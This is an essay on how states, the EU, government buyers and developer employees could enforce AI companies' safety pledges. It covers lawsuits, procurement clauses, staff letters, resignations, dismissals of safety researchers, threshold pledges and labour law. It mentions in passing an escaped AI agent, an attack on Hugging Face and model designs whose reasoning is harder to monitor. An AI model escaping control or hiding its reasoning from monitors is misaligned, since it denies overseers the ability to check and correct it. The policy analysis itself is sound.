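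California's suit is stronger evidence of willingness because the state has so much to lose. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta, who brought the suit, had said in September that his team was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic, according to Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026).

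In August, OpenAI urged California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This makes it harder for legislators to argue that tougher enforcement would drive the industry away. Stricter rules may also suit a large company like OpenAI, which can afford to comply more easily than its smaller rivals.

The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. Its mildest tool is a request for information, and it can fine developers that give false or misleading answers. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model and then order changes. This sequence is sensible for a regulator that knows less than the developer, but four months is too short to judge whether the Commission will follow it to the end.

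### Coordination between governments

US states already coordinate to some extent. In August, several attorneys general signed a joint letter to OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Attorneys general can share evidence and file similar suits without the antitrust risk that private companies would face. Each can also sue alone, so if one state declines to sue a developer, the others still can.

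The federal government is a bigger obstacle. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. If a challenge to SB 53 succeeded, California would lose its most direct power to enforce safety frameworks. General consumer laws are harder to challenge this way because they apply to every business.

Like customers, governments are tempted to free-ride, because a country that stops its own developer from releasing a dangerous model gives up tax revenue and may lose a military advantage to a rival. Governments may therefore be more willing to punish foreign developers than their own. The EU would mostly be punishing foreign developers, unlike the United States or China.

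Punishing a foreign developer can also provoke its home government to retaliate. In December 2025, the US trade representative threatened to restrict European service companies in response to the EU's treatment of American technology firms. If the Commission ordered an American model off the market, it would have to expect retaliation against companies that had nothing to do with AI safety.

After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced on 25 September 2026 that the United States and China would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The channel could help one government warn the other about an escaped agent, much as the Maghribi traders' letters spread news of a cheat. But neither government has publicly promised to punish its own developers for breaking a pledge, or to accept the other's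 finding that they broke one.

Allied governments could begin by recognising each other's audits. If an EU-approved auditor found that a developer had skipped a required test, New York or California could use the finding to open its own investigation. Each government would still set its own penalties, and the developer would face several investigations after one breach.

### Safety pledges in public purchasing rules

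No public purchasing rule is known to require a supplier to follow its own safety framework. The European Commission has published model contract terms for public bodies that buy AI, but they are voluntary and written mainly for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring or public services.

A government can attach conditions to the AI models it buys, as the US federal government does. Under a July 2025 executive order, agencies may buy only language models that meet the administration's standards of truthfulness and political neutrality, and contracts must include those standards. If the supplier breaks them and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for the cost of removing the model.

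An agency could use almost the same clause to enforce a developer's safety framework. Even if losing the contract would barely hurt the developer, the contract would give the agency a reason to ask for evidence of each promised test, and the agency could publish the result for other customers.

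## Researchers and other employees: letters, resignations and refusing jobs

A developer's own researchers may know the same day that it has skipped a safety test, while customers, insurers and regulators usually find out only if somebody tells them. The company also needs at least some of those researchers to train its next model. Employees have made the most effective threat against an AI developer so far. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff said they might leave for Microsoft if their chief executive was not reinstated, and the board gave way within two days. However, no large group of employees is publicly known to have threatened to stop work over a broken safety pledge.

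### Four campaigns

In 2018, Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI under a programme called Project Maven. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Giving up the contract cost Google little, because it was tiny compared with the company's other business. The Pentagon found other suppliers. In February 2025, Google removed the ban on weapons from its principles, and the employees had no way to enforce the original pledge.

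OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By Monday, according to Euro2day's *Ανταρσία στην OpenAI*, 490 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought him back. More than 700 of about 770 staff soon signed. Altman had his job back by Wednesday morning.

The next large letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", came out during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026. It asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to keep refusing the two military uses that Anthropic had refused. By 2 March, 691 Google employees and 96 OpenAI employees had signed (The New American's *Tech Workers Push Back Against DOD Demands for AI*), and the total later approached 900. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon anyway. It said the deal ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, but one of its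 research scientists, Aiden McLaughlin, wrote publicly that he didn't think it was "worth it" (Outlook Business' *‘Cancel ChatGPT' Movement*). In April, when Google was reportedly close to accepting classified military work, more than 560 of its employees asked it to refuse all such work (ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*).

"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, was the letter with the most support across the industry. Its signers asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. They did not ask for a slowdown yet and did not say what they would do if the government ignored them. A copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 1,134 signatures from the first day, 267 of them anonymous. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an estimate,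 based on LinkedIn, that 9.8% of staff signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind division.

| Campaign | Demand | Share of staff | Cost of joining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | End one military contract | About 5% of Google | Low for signers; about a dozen gave up their jobs | Google let the contract lapse |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | Reinstate Altman and replace the board | More than 90% | Low, because Microsoft had offered jobs | Altman returned; most of the board left |
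| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Refuse two military uses | Under 0.5% of Google; around 1% of OpenAI | Some risk to careers | OpenAI signed a deal, then tightened it after a public backlash |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Government tools for a possible slowdown | 2% to 10% | Very low, because two of the employers endorsed it | Public support from OpenAI and Anthropic |

The share of staff who sign a letter is a poor guide to its result. In 2018, signatures from about 5% of Google's staff were enough because the company had to give up little to meet their demand. Nearly twice that share of Anthropic's staff, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed "Pacing the Frontier", but they were not asking Anthropic to give up anything. According to the letter, this was because each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A demand that a developer withdraw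 a profitable model would meet much more resistance than either request.

### Why OpenAI's board believed the threat

A worker who threatens to resign usually risks losing income, and the employer can carry on without one person. The signers wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for all OpenAI employees in a new subsidiary, which removed the risk to their income. Microsoft also had the computing power and a licence to OpenAI's technology, so the team could have resumed much of its work there.

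The number of signers solved the second problem. A company that loses 5% of its staff can reassign their work, but OpenAI could hardly have operated after losing more than 90%. The signatures were public, so employees could see how many others had signed, and their colleagues would have known if they backed out. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member who had helped remove Altman, also signed. After that, the directors could not expect the staff to split. The letter appeared three days after the dismissal, before the board had time to recruit replacements or negotiate with employees individually.

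Employees also had a financial reason to join the revolt. They were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the deal was in doubt without Altman. Because the board gave way, nobody knows how many of them would have left.

Employees who wanted to punish a broken safety pledge could easily copy the public signatures, and they could act as quickly if they had agreed beforehand on what counted as a breach. Rivals would gladly hire a developer's best-known researchers, but few could hire everyone, and in 2026 most of the leading ones had weakened their own pledges. Moving to such a rival would still hurt the developer that broke its pledge, but it might do little for safety.

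Near-unanimity is the hardest part to repeat. LinkedIn listed 10,473 OpenAI employees in July 2026, about fourteen times as many as worked there in 2023. The employees in 2023 all knew that the board had dismissed Altman, but employees responding to a broken safety pledge would probably disagree about whether a late report or a skipped test was serious. A successful refusal would also reduce the value of their shares.

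A smaller group might be enough if it had the right skills. For example, a training run might depend on forty engineers who understand its software, and thirty of them might refuse to start it until the company finishes a promised safety test. The company could probably replace them eventually, but that might take several months, while completing the test might take two weeks. The threat is believable because finishing the test would delay the company less than replacing the engineers.

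### What refusing costs

The most sought-after employees have little to fear from unemployment. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a November 2026 essay, argues that leading researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each and are nearly impossible to replace, so a company would negotiate if a dozen of them threatened to walk out. The argument is plausible for those researchers but much less so for junior engineers or for workers on H-1B visas, who generally have no more than 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor or leave the United States.

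Developers pay much of a researcher's salary in shares that vest, or become the employee's own, over several years. A researcher whose $8 million grant vests evenly over four years would give up $6 million by leaving after one year, or $2 million by leaving after three. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told Mills that he left two months before his first shares would have vested.

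Anthropic's public offering that November changed this calculation in two ways. Employees with vested shares can eventually sell them, usually after a waiting period, and those who have sold can better afford to resign. Until they sell, a walkout could cost them money by lowering the share price, even if they kept their jobs. An employee with $5 million in shares would lose $500,000 if the price fell by 10%. CoinGape's *Anthropic and OpenAI Employees Raise Safety Concerns Over Unreleased AI Models* reported that Anthropic's shares had already slipped below the offering price within a week. OpenAI's staff have a reason to keep quiet until their own company goes public.

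Confidentiality terms used to be a more direct threat. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned that spring, refused to sign. The company dropped the terms after the press reported them. In June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking for further protections, including for staff who raised concerns anonymously. Stars and Stripes (2024) quoted their complaint that the companies had "strong financial incentives" to limit oversight. Employees still have ordinary confidentiality duties, and a researcher may need a developer's own documents to prove that it skipped a test.

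### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, and that it gave him no details and nothing in writing (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

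OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces in full a note from the company's research leaders. They said an internal investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described, but did not say what it was. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said the company was still finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

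The researchers denied leaking OpenAI's secrets and said they were not the source of a press article about new OpenAI model designs whose reasoning is harder to monitor, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They also said Wang had told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email. Rob Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, thought OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals were probably a pretext, since it gave each of the three a different reason in meetings held at the same hour. He also cited a Wall Street Journal report that the dismissals grew out of a leak investigation, which fits OpenAI's account better than it fits a simple reprisal.

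Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI may have good reasons to keep the details private and also has an interest in doing so. But the dismissals make refusal more frightening whatever the motive. Even if the researchers broke a clear rule, colleagues who don't know which one can't protect themselves by obeying it, so a cautious employee will avoid METR altogether and think twice before organising a letter. Wang urged the remaining staff to take a stand, but no mass resignation or strike is publicly known to have followed.

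### People who resigned alone

Several employees gave public warnings when they left in 2026. El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* counts Coxon's as the twelfth such departure since former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021.

| When, in 2026 | Who left | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|
| February | Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI | Advertising in ChatGPT could lead the company to manipulate users |
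| 9 February | Mrinank Sharma, head of safeguards research at Anthropic | Constant pressure to set aside what matters most |
| 7 March | Caitlin Kalinowski, head of hardware and robotics at OpenAI | The Pentagon deal needed more deliberation |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic | Both companies were racing towards superintelligence |
| Early October | David Robinson, lead writer of OpenAI's safety reports | A weak safety culture |

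None of these complaints was mainly about a particular broken pledge. An earlier case comes closest. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new team studying how to control very capable AI a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Jan Leike, who ran the team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. The press reported that the team never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI disbanded the team, and Leike went to Anthropic.

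The resignations of early 2026 had no visible effect on policy either. Fifteen days after Sharma left, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI had already announced tighter language in its Pentagon contract when Kalinowski resigned.

Coxon's departure had more effect. The post in which he accused both of his former employers of "gambling with our lives" had more than 115 million views within about a day. Some senior Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him but stayed in their jobs (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development (Fortune, 2026). Four days after the resignation, Amodei published his essay on slowing down, and he and Altman promised to admit outside evaluators.

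In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz calls Coxon the tipping point. The timing supports this, but Amodei had signed "Pacing the Frontier" six weeks earlier, and the reports on the attack on Hugging Face had come out in late August. Coxon probably hastened a change that was already under way. He was also unusually credible. He gave up his shares and said he was leaving the industry, so it was hard to accuse him of promoting either company or a competitor.

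### Refusing to join

Applicants have less to lose by refusing a job than employees do by protesting or resigning, since applicants have no unvested shares and owe the developer no confidentiality. Their refusal is also harder to see, because developers seldom announce that a candidate turned them down. Applicants therefore need a public pledge if they want their decision to influence anyone else.

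Job-seekers have made such pledges in other disputes. In 2019, more than a thousand students at American universities promised not to work for Palantir, a data-analysis company, because of its contracts with immigration authorities. Palantir kept hiring and has since grown considerably. In 2018, thousands of AI researchers, including the founders of DeepMind, promised not to take part in developing lethal autonomous weapons. That pledge had no means of enforcement, and DeepMind's parent company dropped its own ban on weapons work in 2025.

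Many people can refuse a company's jobs without any pledge to do so. Former recruiters told CNBC in 2019 that the share of graduates from top universities who accepted Facebook's job offers had fallen from about 85% to between 35% and 55% after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. Facebook said the figures were wrong, and its workforce still grew by about a quarter that year.

Refusing jobs at a developer probably matters mainly when few people can do the work. If a developer has 100 vacancies for software engineers and 2,000 qualified applicants, it can still fill every post when 500 of them refuse. But if it needs five specialists in a rare technique and only twelve people have the skill, eight refusals would leave it one short.

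Safety posts are a poor target for this kind of pressure, because a developer can leave them empty or reorganise the work. OpenAI reassigned the head of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2024. His successor had left the post by April 2025, and the company then spread the work across several teams under a committee, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. If the people who care most about safety refuse to join, the developer may keep building models at the same speed with fewer people checking them. A pledge to refuse jobs would have more force if engineers who train the models signed it.

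### Pledges that bind only if enough people sign

An employee who would join a mass refusal may still be unwilling to go first. A threshold pledge deals with this by having each person promise to act only if a stated number of others make the same promise, so nobody is obliged to act until that number is reached.

Take a developer with 1,000 researchers. Twenty would stop work over a serious breach whatever anybody else did. Another 80 would stop if at least 100 people took part in total, 200 more if at least 300 did, and a further 300 if at least 600 did. The remaining 400 would never join. Without a pledge, the first twenty stop work and the others, seeing only twenty, stay at their desks. With a pledge, the result depends on the threshold:

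| Threshold | People willing to sign | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 people stop work |
| 300 | 300 | 300 people stop work |
| 600 | 600 | 600 people stop work |
| 700 | 600 | The pledge never takes effect |

The same researchers, with the same opinions, could produce a refusal by 20 people or by 600, depending on the threshold the organisers set. A higher threshold attracts people who will refuse only if many others do, but the organisers don't know how many such people there are, and if they set the threshold too high, the refusal doesn't happen.

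The success at 600 is fragile. If sixty signers backed out on the day, the 300 who wanted at least 600 participants would have reason to go back to work, and others might follow. Organisers would do better to set the threshold at what the most hesitant signers require and keep collecting names, so that a few defections don't bring participation below it. They could also keep names secret until the pledge takes effect and publish them all at once, which protects signers beforehand and makes backing out afterwards embarrassing.

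*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a version for the whole industry. Its author would first survey researchers about the terms they might accept. Signers would then agree to stop work on advancing AI for a fixed number of months if enough peers across the leading companies also signed. A website would show how many had signed at each company without naming the companies. The paper acknowledges practical problems, such as confirming that signers work where they say they do without exposing them to their employers.

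That pledge would respond to the general danger of the race, but researchers could also make a pledge that takes effect only after a breach. They might promise to stop work if an independent auditor found that their employer had released a model without a promised test, and to return once the employer had completed the test. Employees would then know in advance what would start and end the refusal.

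"We Will Not Be Divided" used a similar idea but set no threshold. Its signers wrote that the Pentagon's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The letter showed employees how many colleagues shared their view but did not commit anyone to act on it.

### What the law protects

The National Labor Relations Act, the main US law on organising at work, protects two or more employees who act together over their pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. An employer may not fire them for this, even if they strike, but it can hire permanent replacements and make the strikers wait for a vacancy. The law does not cover supervisors, which could exclude many senior researchers who direct other people's work.

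This protection does not usually cover disputes about the safety of a product. In a 2004 case, the federal labour board held that the law did not protect nursing home workers who had reported dangerous heat, because they were concerned about the residents and not about their own working conditions. Researchers who struck because a model might help terrorists would face the same objection.

Astral Codex Ten points out that some safety demands are also about working conditions, such as the number of people on a safety team, protection for whistleblowers, and the prospect that AI will replace the researchers. Employees could build a demand around one of these, but the company would argue that the workplace issue was only an excuse. The essay also argues that legal protection matters little because no developer would dare to fire dozens of leading researchers at once. That may be true, although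 OpenAI was willing to fire three.

The same essay suggests that staff groups at two developers could agree to strike if either company adopted a dangerous technique, so that neither employer would fear falling behind. US antitrust law exempts much ordinary union activity, but the exemption is weaker when workers combine with companies or pursue aims unrelated to their jobs. The essay concedes that its example may be borderline legal. If executives quietly encouraged the deal, a court could treat it as an agreement between competitors.

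Whistleblower laws protect employees' disclosures, which other groups need to recognise a breach. California's general law protects employees who report a suspected legal violation to the government or to someone at work with the power to investigate it. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so reporting a breach of one to the attorney general can now qualify for this protection. SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

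None of this clearly protects an employee who posts the evidence on social media or gives it to a nonprofit without permission. Anthropic's staff gained another protected way to report wrongdoing when the company went public, because federal law protects employees of public companies who tell the Securities and Exchange Commission that investors have been misled. Retaliation is still difficult to prove, since an employer can usually give another reason for a dismissal. A researcher who complains internally before evidence leaks also becomes an obvious suspect.

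### Whether AI is weakening employees' leverage

Employees can threaten a developer only while it needs them. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and that its engineers produced about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter as they had in 2024 (Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*). Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, a figure that critics of the company cite in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. That share was below 1% in February.

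It is easy to read too much into these figures. More code does not necessarily mean more progress, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude leads. People still review and direct the work, including the work in that 26%. Nobody has yet built an AI system that develops its successor without people.

As AI tools reduce the number of researchers a developer needs, more of them have to join a walkout to cause a delay. Suppose a developer with 1,000 researchers needs 800 of them to keep its next model on schedule. If 300 stop work, the model is late. If better AI tools reduce the number it needs to 500, the same 300 can leave without delaying the model, and organisers would have to persuade more than half the researchers.

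For a while, some employees could gain leverage instead. When an engineer who supervises many AI agents leaves, the company loses more output than it would if that engineer wrote every line by hand, at least until a colleague takes over the agents. The people who choose research directions or judge whether a model is safe may also become harder to replace as routine work disappears. Leverage would then shift from the workforce as a whole to a few senior people, who tend to own the most shares.

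Astral Codex Ten warns that AI could start making researchers obsolete as early as 2027, so they may never have as much leverage again. That date is a guess, but the argument for preparing early doesn't depend on it. A threshold pledge takes months to organise, and its organisers would lose bargaining power each time the developer automated more of the work.

### The case for staying

Many safety-minded employees think they do more good by keeping their jobs. If a careful researcher resigns, the company may hire somebody less careful or nobody at all. Insiders can object before a decision becomes final, and they have access to evidence the public will never see. Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, and Mowshowitz thought the report on GPT-6 Astra was full of alarming findings. A successor might write more reassuring reports.

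Employees who stayed were still pressing their companies in November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, which relays an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether their newest models could ever be released safely, and some wanted development to stop. Anthropic said it had delayed preparations for training a recent model so that it could strengthen its security. It has not said how far its staff influenced the decision, so the delay is at most suggestive evidence of employee influence.

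People who stay also lend a developer their reputation and labour, and they may grow used to compromises they would once have refused. Each compromise can seem too small to resign over. The senior Anthropic employees who endorsed Coxon's warning about the company continued to work for it.

Employees who stay have influence partly because they could leave. Wiblin argues that companies listen to internal objections because they fear losing talented people and struggling to hire more. A developer could ignore its safety-minded employees if it knew they would all stay whatever happened. Employees can keep the threat of leaving credible by telling managers which breaches would make them resign, and by agreeing on those breaches with colleagues.

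Employees can also refuse a single task without resigning. A safety researcher might decline to approve a report that omits a failed test, and an engineer might decline to start a training run until the promised safeguards are ready. This puts less of their income at risk than resigning and targets the work that would break the pledge. The company can easily reassign the task if only one engineer refuses, so this too would work best if everyone able to do the task had agreed beforehand not to take it over.
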